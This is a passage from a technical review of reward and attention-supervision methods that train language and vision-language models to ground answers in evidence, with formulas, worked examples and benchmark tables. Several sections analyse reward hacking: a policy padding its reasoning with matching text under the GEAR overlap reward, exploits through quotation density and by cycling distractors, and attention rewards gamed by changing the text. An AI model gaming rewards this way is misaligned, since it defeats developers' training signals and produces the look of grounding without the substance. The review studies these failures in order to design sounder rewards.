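This removes one kind of spurious match. "Arden Lodge closed in 1913" shares three words with the gold sentence, but it appears elsewhere in the input, so it scores 0.

The reward then divides F1 by a cap τ and pays nothing extra above it:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\min(F_1,\tau)}{\tau}$$

The cap removes the incentive to copy more once the overlap is large enough. Whitecross and Rahimi set it to 0.4 for ordinary questions, because often only a small part of the gold passage is relevant. At that setting, any quarter of the passage gets the full score, and so does a quotation that contains the whole passage and is up to four times as long. In the Arden example, quoting only "Arden Mill" gives an F1 of 20/35, or 0.57, which is above the cap, so the policy gets the full score for a quotation that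 omits the year. For table lookups, Whitecross and Rahimi set the cap to 0.9, so the full score requires a quotation between about 82% and 122% of the passage's length.

A policy could also exploit the overlap score by quoting the whole document piece by piece, because only the best-matching quotation for each gold passage counts and irrelevant quotations do not lower the score. A density penalty prevents this. It exempts a few quotations, allows four more per 1,024 tokens, and halves the evidence reward for every four beyond that. For example, if two quotations are exempt on a single-fact question, a 1,024-token output with 22 quotations keeps one sixteenth of its evidence reward. A further penalty applies to quotations shorter than five characters and to unpaired markers. The models made 20 to 40 quotations per output early in training, but this soon fell to five to seven.

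The total reward combines the evidence score R_ret with the answer score R_ans and a score for correct format:

$$R=0.2\,R_{format}+0.4\cdot\frac{R_{ans}+R_{ret}}{2}+0.4\left(\sqrt{(R_{ans}+0.01)(R_{ret}+0.01)}-0.01\right)$$

If the format is correct, a right answer with a perfect quotation gets 1.0, and a wrong answer with no useful quotation gets 0.2. A right answer without the evidence and a wrong answer with it both get 0.44. The last term acts as a soft gate in both directions, lowering the reward when either the answer or the evidence is missing, whereas Chen and colleagues reward any right answer far more than any wrong one. Rewarding both kinds of partial success equally gives the model more to learn from early in training, but a policy that quotes well and answers badly then gets the same reward as one that answers well from memory.

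The resulting 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 92.8 on the RULER benchmark, up from 81.8 before training, although the training inputs had at most 10,000 tokens and the tests went up to 128,000. The new quotation mechanism and the training data also contributed to that gain. A more direct test of the reward kept the mechanism but gave the model full marks for evidence whether or not it quoted the right evidence. Average accuracy over ten kinds of task then fell from 71.3% to 65.5%.

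Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding matching evidence, because the change also removed the penalties. The largest drop, from 86.5% to 70.1%, came on counting tasks that need no quotation. Without them, the average drop is 4.6 points instead of 5.8. On these tasks, the full reward never compares quotations with gold evidence, so its only direct effect is to penalise excessive or malformed quoting. The penalties may therefore account for part of the benefit, although habits learned on other tasks could also carry over to counting.

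Enforced copying helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Without the decoder's restriction but with the same reward, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 72.1% on table lookups after a mathematics problem, but rose from 62.2% to 70.2% on questions that combine several passages. Exact quotation matters for a random string of characters, but less for a fact that the model can put in its own words.

### Rewarding copied phrases

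Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Copy Less, Ground More* that models copy heavily even without such encouragement. They measured the share of three-token sequences in a model's reasoning that also occur in its input. On arithmetic problems buried in 8,000 tokens of filler, the share ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, and it rose with input length for all seven models tested. They also measured the overlap in ten-token sequences for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 64,000-token inputs. Its accuracy was 55% to 64% when less than 40% of these sequences came from the input, and it fell to 11% and then to zero as the share grew.

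This is a correlation, and a model may copy more because it is already failing to solve the problem. The pattern held among problems with the same number of reasoning steps, so difficulty measured by step count does not explain it. Correct answers were also associated with more copying from the relevant sentences and less from the filler.

Their reward, GEAR, turns this into a training signal:

$$R=R_{acc}+\alpha\cdot\text{Overlap}(y,\text{evidence})-\beta\cdot\text{Overlap}(y,\text{distractors})$$

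R_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and y is the model's reasoning. Each overlap is the share of three-token sequences in y that occur in the corresponding part of the input. Sequences found in both parts do not count as distractor overlap. The weights are α = 0.1 and β = 0.3.

If each word counts as one token and the answer is right, reasoning that consists of the Mill sentence has three sequences, all from the evidence, and earns 1.1. Reasoning that copies both Arden sentences has eight sequences, of which three match each sentence, and earns 1 + 0.0375 − 0.1125, or about 0.93. A paraphrase such as "The mill shut down in 1931" matches nothing and earns 1.0.

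GEAR and the quotation reward are grounded in annotated evidence, so echoing the phrasing of a reference answer earns nothing. But both still detect that evidence by matching surface text. A policy that quotes the Mill sentence and then misreads the year gets the full overlap score, while one that uses the sentence without quoting it gets none. GEAR also has no correctness gate, although its weights are small enough that a right answer always earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1.

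Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies its clipping to whole outputs instead of single tokens. These are average scores over five benchmarks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens:

| Reward | 9B | 35B-A3B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 59.2 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Answer | 70.2 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Answer and evidence overlap | 61.9 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
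| Answer, evidence overlap and distractor penalty | 74.8 | 76.2 | 77.4 |

All three models did worse when rewarded for overlap with the evidence than when rewarded for the answer alone. On the RULER benchmark with shorter inputs, the overlap reward doubled the 35-billion-parameter model's average reasoning from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. The share copied from the input rose only from 35.7% to 36.6%, so the amount copied also roughly doubled. Adding the distractor penalty cut reasoning to 2,066 tokens and the copied share to 27.0%.

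This is reward hacking with a grounded target, since the policy wrote more matching text but answered fewer questions correctly. Fang and colleagues attribute it to indiscriminate copying from all parts of the input. The formula suggests that the policy may instead be repeating the evidence, which raises the share of sequences that match it. Copying a distractor lowers that share unless the distractor and the evidence have phrases in common. Their published figures for copying after training do not separate evidence from distractors, so they fit either explanation. Although the overlap term has a weight of only 0.1, it alone determines the advantages in a group where every answer is right.

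The distractor penalty also did harm by itself. On inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the smallest model averaged 72.0 with only the penalty added to the answer reward, compared with 78.5 for the answer reward and 81.3 for the full version. The balance between the terms turned out to be delicate:

| α (evidence) | β (distractors) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 78.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 78.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 81.3 |
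| 0.1 | 0.5 | 80.5 |

With equal weights, GEAR did no better than the answer reward. Fang and colleagues compared different weights on the benchmarks they used for their main results, so part of the smallest model's gain may come from picking the best setting. The two larger models also gained with that setting, so picking it is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Paying for evidence that makes the answer likelier

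Matching a gold list has a weakness even when the list is perfect, because it judges the final selection and not the steps that led to it. A model may pick up a distractor, find a better passage and discard the first one, and a score for the final set gives no separate credit for the correction. Gao and Marttinen let the policy edit a set of evidence as it works. It can add a passage, link two passages, drop one, or answer. A second language model with frozen parameters, called the verifier, reads only the question Q and the current evidence E. The method records ℓ, the verifier's average negative log-probability per token of the gold answer, and gives the evidence the value

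$$V(E)=\frac{\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}$$

apart from a small constant in the denominator. V is 0 if the evidence does not help the verifier predict the answer, and close to 1 if it makes the answer nearly certain.

Suppose the Mill sentence gives V = 0.8 and adding the Lodge sentence lowers it to 0.6. Dropping the Lodge sentence then earns a reward of 0.2, the change in V. A policy could collect this reward repeatedly by adding and dropping the same distractor, so the method allows at most seven additions, three drops and four links.

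Additions need more care, because a passage may be useless until another one joins it. If two passages each have a value of 0 but together have 0.8, a reward for immediate improvement would credit only the second. The method therefore mixes the immediate gain with the loss in value that would follow from removing the passage at the end:

$$r_{add}=0.6\,\big[V(E_k)-V(E_{k-1})\big]+0.4\,\big[V(E_{final})-V(E_{final}\setminus e)\big]$$

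Here E_k is the evidence after the addition, e is the added passage, and the second bracket counts as zero if it is negative or the policy has dropped the passage by the end. The first passage now earns 0.32 and the second 0.80 (ignoring a limit on the size of the immediate gain). The reward for linking passages i and j is their joint contribution beyond what each adds alone:

$$V(E)-V(E\setminus i)-V(E\setminus j)+V(E\setminus\{i,j\})$$

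This expression equals 0.8 for the complementary pair. If each passage alone had a value of 0.8 and the pair also had a value of 0.8, the expression would be negative and the link would receive no reward.

GRPO compares each action with others of the same type in the group and updates only that action's tokens. So training can make a bad addition less likely and the drop that corrected it more likely, even when both occur in the same rollout.

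The three models scored 36.6, 43.5 and 48.8 on LongBench v2, 3.2 to 4.0 points above the strongest baseline. The baseline that matched a gold list learned to find relevant chunks but kept many distractors. In a test on 150 questions, Gao and Marttinen found that their method covered more than 85% of the gold chunks and kept fewer distractors. The variant without the reward for dropping passages kept more distractors than any other variant they tried.

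The reward does not compare passages with gold evidence, so a passage could earn credit for making the answer string more probable even if it doesn't support the answer. A sentence saying that Arden Bridge opened in 1931 might do this. In two checks of the verifier's reliability, replacing it with a different model hardly changed the results, and scoring the gold answer against similar wrong answers raised the LongBench v2 figure only from 43.5 to 44.1. Neither check establishes that the passages justify the answer. The reward's counterfactual tests apply only to the verifier, and the policy itself may have answered for other reasons.

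### Penalising unsupported notes

*CoEM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks support more directly. Its model reads a document in pieces that it cannot revisit, carrying forward a short memory of facts and some verbatim excerpts whose relevance is still unclear. Keeping these excerpts is useful because relevance often becomes clear only later in the text. This was true of some of the evidence for 32% to 45% of questions in random samples from three question sets.

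Before a fact enters the memory, a small frozen classifier estimates whether the cited excerpts entail it, and the system rejects the fact if the estimate falls below a threshold. The evidence reward at each reading step t is never positive:

$$r_t=-\lambda_v\cdot(\text{rejected facts})-\lambda_f\cdot(\text{invalid operations})$$

The weights λ set the size of each penalty. Each step's training signal includes the penalties from all later steps, so the policy can be penalized for a bad decision about what to keep when the consequences appear.

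In the Arden example, the classifier should reject "Arden Mill closed in 1913" when the model cites the Mill sentence, and accept "Arden Lodge closed in 1913", which is true but useless. A policy that writes no notes avoids every penalty. The evidence reward checks only whether the cited text supports each note, which requires no labelled evidence. The model learns which facts are relevant only from the separate reward for the final answer.

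On inputs of 6,400 documents, the 9-billion-parameter version's answer F1 was 10.4 to 11.4 points higher than that of the strongest rival memory system. The rivals organise their memories differently, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the evidence reward.

### Where the gold evidence comes from

Rewarding a model for finding the gold evidence requires that evidence to be marked. Marking tens of thousands of long documents by hand would be expensive, so Chen and colleagues automated the work. They divided each document into 64 chunks, used embeddings to group chunks on related themes, and took four groups. A language model with 235 billion parameters wrote three questions for each group, with answers and a list of the chunks it considered necessary. The same model then rated every question from 1 to 10, and Chen and colleagues kept the best question for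 each document if it scored at least 9.

That makes twelve questions and twelve ratings for each document kept, or over 550,000 of each for the final 46,000 documents. The gold evidence consists of the chunks that one model judged necessary to answer a question it had written itself. If the model left out a chunk that also supports the answer, the reward penalises the policy for finding that chunk.

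Fang and colleagues first picked one to three short stretches of a document, then had a model write a question that those stretches answer. A model then answered the question from those stretches alone, and they discarded the question if the two answers differed. This check shows that the chosen evidence is sufficient, but not that it is unique. When a document states the same fact twice, the statement that wasn't picked counts as a distractor, and GEAR deducts reward for quoting its distinctive phrases. Fang and colleagues also used two generators of artificial problems, which record where they place each relevant fact and so provide labels without separate annotation.

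Whitecross and Rahimi also used several existing question sets in which the supporting passages were already known. Their set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles didn't identify the supporting passages, so a single quotation from anywhere earned the full overlap score. Accuracy on those questions was 72.2% with the evidence reward and 76.0% without it.

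## How are models trained to attend to the correct evidence, and what do they gain?

Training can also target a model's attention instead of the evidence it writes down. Developers measure how much of the model's attention falls on the evidence, then use that measurement either in a loss that changes the weights directly or in a reward for the whole rollout. In two text-only studies, they train attention to find the right passages or words, while in the vision-language studies they train it as a model answers questions about images.

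### What the mass measures

In symbols, with G for the set of gold-evidence tokens, one head's attention mass at position t is

$$M_t=\sum_{j\in G}\alpha_{t,j}$$

Each method needs a rule for combining these sums across heads and output tokens. Averaging over heads can hide large differences. If one head puts 0.90 of its weight on the Mill sentence and another puts 0.20 there, their mean is 0.55, and the negative logarithm of that mean is 0.60. Averaging the two heads' negative logarithms instead gives 0.86, because the logarithm penalises the second head's low mass heavily.

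Some methods pick out a few attention heads instead. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, ranked 128 heads by how strongly they attended to marked image regions on 96 questions, and trained the top ten. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, use the two heads whose attention to the relevant region correlated most strongly with correct answers. EASE, the method in *Attend to Evidence*, averages all the heads in one layer, two thirds of the way through the model.

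The choice of output tokens matters too. In the Arden answer, attention to the Mill sentence is most useful just before the model writes the year. A model that reasons at length may take the fact from its source early and copy it from its own reasoning at the end. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model. They compared the selected heads' attention to an object with their attention to an equally large piece of background. The object received about 0.75 of the combined attention where the reasoning stated a visual fact, but 0.50 at the final answer, as it would under uniform attention.

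Another choice is how to normalise the attention. In the earlier example, the Mill sentence received 0.30 of all the head's weight and 0.55 of its weight on the two input sentences. The negative logarithm is 1.20 for the first share and about 0.6 for the second. Training can raise the first share by taking weight from the question, but to raise the second it has to move weight from the Lodge sentence to the Mill sentence. EASE and the method of Wang and colleagues both count only attention within the image.

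Attention mass also has to be compared with a baseline, because uniform attention gives a region that covers 40% of an image a mass of 0.40. The total also doesn't show how attention is divided, since 0.55 could be 0.50 on one necessary passage and 0.05 on another. To measure how well attention covers several regions, *Attend to Evidence* counts a region only if its share of attention is more than twice its share of the image.

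### A loss and a reward use the mass differently

Suppose that just before writing the year, the model puts a mass of 0.55 on the Mill sentence in one rollout and 0.15 in another. The simplest attention loss is the negative logarithm of the mass:

$$L=-\log M$$

This gives 0.60 for the first rollout and 1.90 for the second. Let e_j be the score q·k/√d that the head computes for token j before the softmax. Differentiating the loss gives

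$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_j}=\begin{cases}-\alpha_j\,\dfrac{1-M}{M} & j\in G\\[2mm] \alpha_j & j\notin G\end{cases}$$

The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it raises the scores of the gold tokens and lowers all the others. The upward push on the gold tokens totals 1 − M, which is 0.45 in the first rollout and 0.85 in the second. The gradient then backpropagates to the parameters that produce the queries and keys.

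A related loss compares the whole attention distribution P with a target distribution T, using the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,T)=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{T_j}$$

If the target puts 0.95 on the Mill sentence and 0.05 on the Lodge sentence, a model that splits its attention 0.55 to 0.45 has a loss of 0.69, and one that splits it 0.15 to 0.85 has a loss of 2.13. A target of exactly 1 and 0 would make both losses infinite, so methods that use this loss keep some of the target probability outside the evidence.

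An attention reward uses the same two masses only as scores, so no gradient passes through them. In a GRPO group of these two rollouts, the first gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1, and the optimiser makes every token of the first more likely. The policy can therefore raise its average reward by writing text during which its attention already tends to fall on the evidence, even if its attention for any given text stays the same. If both rollouts had a mass of 0.15, the reward would give no training signal, but the loss would still be 1.90 for each.

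### Text: attention that finds passages

Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, supervise attention in a retriever, a network that ranks chunks of a document by how well they match a query. Their data are clinical trial reports in which experts have marked the words that support each conclusion. The retriever, Contriever, turns the query and each chunk into vectors and compares them by cosine. Training combines two terms:

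$$L=\max\big(0,\ \cos(q,c^-)-\cos(q,c^+)+0.2\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{rationale}\,\Vert\,\text{attention})$$

The first term requires the chunk with the evidence, c⁺, to score at least 0.2 higher than a chunk without it, c⁻. The second compares the attention of a special summary token, whose final vector represents the whole chunk, with the words the experts marked. The attention is averaged over the heads of the last layer.

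Among the marked words, nouns and verbs get a weight of 1, numbers 0.7, prepositions 0.3 and punctuation 0. For "Arden Mill closed in 1931", these weights would assign 25% of the target to "closed" and only 17.5% to the year. As written, the formula also applies a softmax to attention weights that already sum to one, which flattens them. In a chunk of 128 tokens, a word that received all the attention would be counted as receiving 2%. If the code follows the formula, attention can never come close to the target.

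Recall at rank one rose by 0.077 and recall at rank five by 0.131, but Vargas and colleagues credit these gains to their choice of c⁻, the most subjective passages from the same document. They claim only that the attention term keeps retrieval competitive while making the attention a better explanation. Their evidence for the better explanation is that sufficiency fell from 0.2073 to 0.0939 with the heavier attention term. Sufficiency usually measures how much a model's output changes when it receives only the highlighted words, so lower is better. The retriever writes no text, so these results don't show whether attention training improves reasoning.

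The method in *Retrieval from Within* (Hoffer, Blau and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a generator. It uses T5Gemma2, whose encoder turns text chunks into vectors and whose decoder attends to those vectors while writing. The decoder first processes the question with ten chunks from an ordinary keyword search. The method then uses the decoder's attention query vectors to score all 759,000 chunks in the collection. To score a chunk, it finds the best match for each query vector among the chunk's vectors and sums these matches. Finally, the decoder answers from the four highest-scoring chunks plus the top chunk from the keyword search.

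The training loss resembles the negative log mass, with chunks in place of tokens:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j\in O}\log\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_n\exp(s_n/\tau)}$$

O is the set of oracle chunks (those annotated as containing the evidence), s_j is the score of chunk j, and τ sets how sharply the softmax separates the scores. Taking the logarithm for each chunk separately keeps a high share for one oracle chunk from masking a low share for another. If two oracle chunks have softmax shares of 0.50 and 0.05, this loss is 1.84, while the negative logarithm of their sum is only 0.60.

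Training changes about 164,000 parameters, in some extra tokens appended to the question and in the weights that combine the decoder's layers. The rest of the model is frozen. This table gives the share of questions answered with an exact match, using the same generator for every retriever:

| Retriever | HotPotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 40.5 | 41.7 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 33.3 |
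| Qwen3 embeddings with reranker | 41.6 | 46.8 | 13.3 | 55.1 | 39.2 |
| Decoder's own queries | 48.8 | 52.3 | 13.9 | 53.7 | 42.2 |

The decoder's queries did best on the first three sets, where questions combine several passages. One passage often links the question to another that contains the answer but shares little of the question's wording. On HotPotQA, the decoder's queries found both passages among the top ten chunks 64.1% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a retriever based on similarity to the question. This comparison is between different retrieval systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the oracle-chunk loss. That loss determines which passages the decoder receives but doesn't change the decoder's attention while it writes an answer.

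### EASE: a loss over the whole image

EASE, a vision-language method, supervises a model's attention as it reasons. It starts from boxes drawn around the relevant parts of an image and turns each box into a bell-shaped distribution, with the edges two standard deviations from the centre. Every box gets equal total weight. EASE then mixes in a uniform distribution over the image, with a weight of 10%. The loss is the KL divergence from the model's attention to this target, averaged over at most 64 sampled tokens of the response. It has a weight of 0.001 in the total loss.

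The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that rewarded only the final answer. EASE and DAPO used the same training questions, drawn from an annotated pool of 127,971. Compared with DAPO, EASE raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 75.7 to 78.8 on Qwen3-VL-4B, from 70.5 to 73.4 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 78.4 to 80.9 on Qwen3-VL-8B. It scored higher on every benchmark with all three models. *Attend to Evidence* gives no error estimates for these gains, but such consistent gains would be unlikely if the true effect were zero.

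The details matter a great deal. These are averages for the smallest model on three of the benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| EASE | 81.8 |
| Boxes moderately misplaced in half the examples | 81.2 |
| KL divergence taken in the other direction | 81.0 |
| No uniform smoothing | 79.8 |
| DAPO, no attention loss | 79.6 |
| Flat box as target | 79.3 |
| No correctness gate | 78.4 |
| Attention from the final layer | 78.1 |
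| Boxes placed at random | 76.2 |

Without the correctness gate, EASE did worse than training with no attention loss. In the Arden example, an ungated loss would train the model to attend to the Mill sentence while writing "Arden Lodge closed in 1913", pairing evidence about one building with a claim about the other. The gate withholds the loss when every rollout is wrong, but even on questions the starting model failed in all eight attempts, 78.5% of training groups contained at least one correct rollout. EASE beat DAPO by 3.4 points on these questions and by 1.6 points on the easiest ones.

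Several other plausible designs, including using the final layer, also did worse than DAPO. A developer who tried only one of them might conclude that attention supervision does not work. The table also uses benchmarks that appear in the main results, so some of EASE's advantage may come from choosing the settings that worked best on those benchmarks.

### Localization heads: a loss on a few tokens

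Wang and colleagues first established which heads to train. Switching off the four heads that attended most strongly to the marked regions cost Qwen3.5-4B 13.2 more points of accuracy than switching off four random heads in the same layers (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 15.5). They call these localization heads. Increasing the heads' total attention to the image made no difference, with accuracy at 74.2% compared with 74.1% before, so their training loss concerns only where in the image the attention falls:

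$$L=-\log\frac{p(G)}{p(G)+p(B)}$$

Here p(G) is a head's attention to the marked object, and p(B) is its attention to a background region of the same size. Uniform attention gives a ratio of 0.5 regardless of the object's size, and attention to text cancels out. The loss applies where the reasoning states a fact about the object. For example, if the model writes "the kite is blue", the loss trains the heads at the step that predicts "kite".

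The model imitated only 65 of its own correct responses for 32 updates, and the attention loss applied to just 44 tokens in 15 of those responses. A control model imitated the same responses in the same order without the attention loss. Both models then went through identical reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They were tested on 1,396 multiple-choice questions about small details in high-resolution images.

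| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.1 |
| Imitation | 74.7 |
| Imitation with attention loss | 76.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 74.4 |
| Imitation with attention loss, then reinforcement learning | 76.1 |

After reinforcement learning, the gap was 1.8 points before rounding, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.9, and the model with the attention loss wrote 20% fewer tokens. The interval comes from resampling the test questions and covers two sets of sampled answers, whose separate gaps were 1.3 and 2.2 points. It does not cover variation between training runs, because Wang and colleagues trained each reinforcement learning configuration only once. Repeating the training with different random seeds would be especially informative because so few tokens were supervised.

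They also kept the attention loss during reinforcement learning, applying it only to correct rollouts. Because this run used a different recipe, they compared it with a separate control that started from the same model but left out the attention loss. Accuracy was 76.6% with the loss and 75.7% without it. The 0.9-point difference has an interval of −0.5 to 2.2, so it may be zero.

The attention changed much more clearly than the accuracy. The heads' preference for the evidence, measured by the ratio in the loss, rose from 0.760 to 0.860 in 50 steps, while in the control it ended at 0.761. Wang and colleagues also compared the gradients at the start. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the answer reward's gradient was about 18 times as large as the attention loss's, but almost perpendicular to the direction that would increase the preference for evidence. The attention loss pushed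 in that direction in all eight groups where it was active. Four of those groups contained only right answers, so the answer reward gave no signal there.

A version for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers without reasoning first, trained the attention heads at the first token of the answer, using 30,000 annotated examples. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained with the attention loss scored 2.5 points higher on two benchmarks than the model trained without it, with an interval of 0.3 to 4.7.

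Wang and colleagues also trained their main model with EASE. It scored 73.6%, the same as with DAPO and slightly below its score before training. Their rerun used a pool of 1,810 questions and a model that reasoned for thousands of tokens, while *Attend to Evidence* used a far larger training set and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Only 13.7% of positions sampled at random from such long reasoning state a visual fact, so EASE's 64 sampled tokens may mostly have fallen where the image mattered little, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

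### Attention as a reward

Saliency-R1 (Gong et al., 2026) trains attention with a reward instead of an added loss. It traces attention from the answer to the reasoning, then from the reasoning to the image, to produce a map over the image. The reward is the share of this map that falls inside a box that a person drew for that question. For example, suppose the answer puts 0.6 of its attention on a reasoning step that puts 0.8 of its own attention inside the box, and 0.4 on a step that puts 0.1 there. The combined attention inside the box is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The full method also accounts for the value vectors and their effect on the output.

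Berger and colleagues argue that a fixed box may penalise other valid ways of reaching the answer. In their method, Self-Saliency, the target depends on what the model has just written. A classifier picks out the reasoning steps that describe the image, and a separate detection model draws boxes around the objects that each step mentions. The score for a step is

$$\phi=\frac{\text{mean attention per patch inside the boxes}}{\text{highest attention on any patch in the image}}$$

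The model divides an image into small squares called patches. The average score over the steps, multiplied by 0.4, is added to the rewards for the answer and the format.

This is grounded supervision only in a weaker sense, because a model can get the full attention reward by describing the wrong object and attending to it. The model therefore has to learn to choose the right object through the reward for the final answer. The equivalent in text would be to reward a model for attending to the sentence about the Lodge while writing about the Lodge.

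To compare the methods fairly, Berger and colleagues retrained the earlier ones on Qwen3-VL-8B. All the trained models started from the same checkpoint and used the same set of about 8,000 questions. These are mean scores over 25 benchmarks:

| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Shared starting checkpoint | 62.7 |
| EASE | 62.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no attention reward | 63.5 |
| Saliency-R1 | 63.6 |
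| Self-Saliency | 64.3 |

Saliency-R1's human-drawn boxes added only 0.1 to the score from reinforcement learning without an attention reward, while Self-Saliency added 0.8. The comparison is well matched but imperfect. Berger and colleagues tuned the weight of their own attention reward but left Saliency-R1's at its published value, and EASE ran in a different training framework. On natural images, EASE beat a DAPO run in that framework by 2.52 points, close to the gain that *Attend to Evidence* reports, but that DAPO run scored slightly below the starting checkpoint.

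The 0.8-point gain in the mean score is uncertain. Berger and colleagues give a standard error for each benchmark but none for the mean. If the benchmarks are independent, the standard error is about 0.3 for each model's mean and about 0.5 for the difference between two models. This is a rough estimate that leaves out variation between training runs, and a question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise. The gain was also uneven across benchmarks. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the score on AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 39.9 to 41.4, while the score on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false descriptions, fell from 57.1 to 55.7.

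The target seems to matter. Replacing the boxes with a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image gave 63.4, and using boxes around objects named in the question gave 63.3. But dividing by the average attention over the image instead of the maximum also removed the gain, giving 63.2. The maximum usually lies near a corner, away from the objects. If the mean attention inside the boxes is 0.02 and the maximum, in a corner patch, is 0.10, the score is 0.2. Halving the corner's attention doubles the score even if the objects get no more. After training, the two rewarded heads had moved attention away from the corners, but most of it went to the rest of the border and only a little towards the centre.

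Berger and colleagues then tested whether training had changed the text or the attention. The trained model's responses averaged 150 tokens, compared with 230 before training, and referred to larger regions. When both models processed the same fixed text, the two rewarded heads put the same share of their attention on the described objects, 0.462. The average over all heads in that layer rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. Most of the improvement in the reward therefore came from writing text that suited the existing attention. In the localization-head experiment, by contrast, the loss moved the trained heads' preference by 0.10 on fixed text.

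### Learning attention from the answer alone

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, train attention without any marked evidence. They take the final layer's attention over all earlier tokens, averaged over its heads, and add this term to the GRPO loss:

$$L=A\cdot\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\Vert\,p_{old})$$

A is the rollout's advantage, p is the current attention and p_old is the attention when the model wrote the rollout. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded measure of the difference between two distributions. Minimising the loss moves attention towards the old pattern if the advantage is positive and away from it if the advantage is negative.

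The derivative of the divergence with respect to the current attention is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{2p}{p+p_{old}}$$

which is zero when p equals p_old. Just after the model has written its rollouts, the two are equal, so the term has no effect until something else in training has moved the attention. For good rollouts, it is an anchor against drift more than a push towards anything new. The method also cannot distinguish a well-founded answer from a lucky one. If a model attends to the Lodge sentence and guesses "1931", the term preserves that attention pattern.

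On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method scored higher than GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. On V*, which asks about small objects in large images, the original model scored 70.7, GRPO 68.6 and this method 73.3. On ChartQA, which asks about charts, the scores were 84.0, 81.7 and 86.4, in the same order. About half of each gain over GRPO therefore comes from recovering the points GRPO lost. These figures are from the results table, and the gains stated in the paper's text differ for both benchmarks.

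Li and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates. V* has only 191 questions, so the 4.7-point gain on it is about nine questions, and Berger and colleagues put the standard error of a single V* score at 2.6 to 2.9 points. The wins across many benchmarks are stronger evidence than any single win. A variant that answered without written reasoning also beat GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks, but Li and colleagues report no GRPO run without reasoning for comparison, so dropping the reasoning could explain some of that result.

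### How much of the gain comes from extra labels?

The methods differ in how much evidence annotation they use, and only some of their gains have confidence intervals:

| Comparison | Gain, points | 95% interval | Evidence labels the baseline did not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE and DAPO, three models | 2.5 to 3.1 | none | Boxes for all training questions |
| Attention loss in imitation, then the same reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 0.5 to 2.9 | Boxes for 44 tokens, and 96 questions to choose heads |
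| Attention loss during reinforcement learning | 0.9 | −0.5 to 2.2 | Boxes for the training questions |
| Attention loss on Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.5 | 0.3 to 4.7 | 30,000 annotated examples |
| Saliency-R1 and no attention reward | 0.1 | none for the mean | Human-drawn boxes for about 8,000 questions |
| Self-Saliency and no attention reward | 0.8 | none for the mean | Boxes from a detector during training |
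| Reinforced Attention Learning and GRPO | −1.1 to 4.7 by benchmark (MME, on another scale, excluded) | none | None |

Annotation can be inexpensive. For EASE, one language model listed the objects a person would need to inspect, two other models drew boxes around them, and a fourth checked the boxes. Outside services cost about $48. Three students then examined 1,586 of the boxes and judged 95.3% valid.

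The boxes give the model information that the baseline lacks. EASE fails with random boxes, which shows that the attention loss helps only when the boxes are in roughly the right place, but not that attention is the best way to use them. A developer could instead reward the model for writing the coordinates of the relevant region, much as text-only methods reward listing the right passages. None of the controlled comparisons in the table gives the baseline the same boxes in that form, so the gains combine the effect of training attention with the effect of knowing where the evidence is.

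## Does attention to the evidence show that the model used it?

Attention weights are part of the computation that produces the answer, and in that sense they are closer to the model's reasoning than an overlap reward, which scores only the finished text. But developers want to know whether the answer depended on the evidence, meaning whether different evidence would have changed it, and attention measures this only indirectly.

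Attention weights can misidentify the evidence a model used. A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose a head gives 0.55 of its weight to a token in the Mill sentence whose value vector has length 1, and 0.05 to a token in the Lodge sentence whose value vector has length 20. The contributions have lengths 0.55 and 1.00, so the Lodge token contributes more with an eleventh of the attention. The head's output may also have little effect on later layers. And because each layer can mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, a head can get the year by attending to the full stop after it.

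Attention could still be a good indicator in practice. But a training target has to meet a higher standard than a gauge. A gauge only has to agree with dependence on the outputs a model already writes, while a target has to keep agreeing as the optimiser pushes it up. (A reward that fails the first test misleads, and one that fails the second can be gamed.)

### The dispute over attention as explanation

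Researchers first argued about attention as a gauge. In 2019, Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, a study of text-only models, mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with high weights should be the ones that matter most to it, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither held reliably. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, such as the effect of removing one word at a time. Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for alternative weights α′ that differed as much as possible from the original weights α but barely changed the prediction ŷ:

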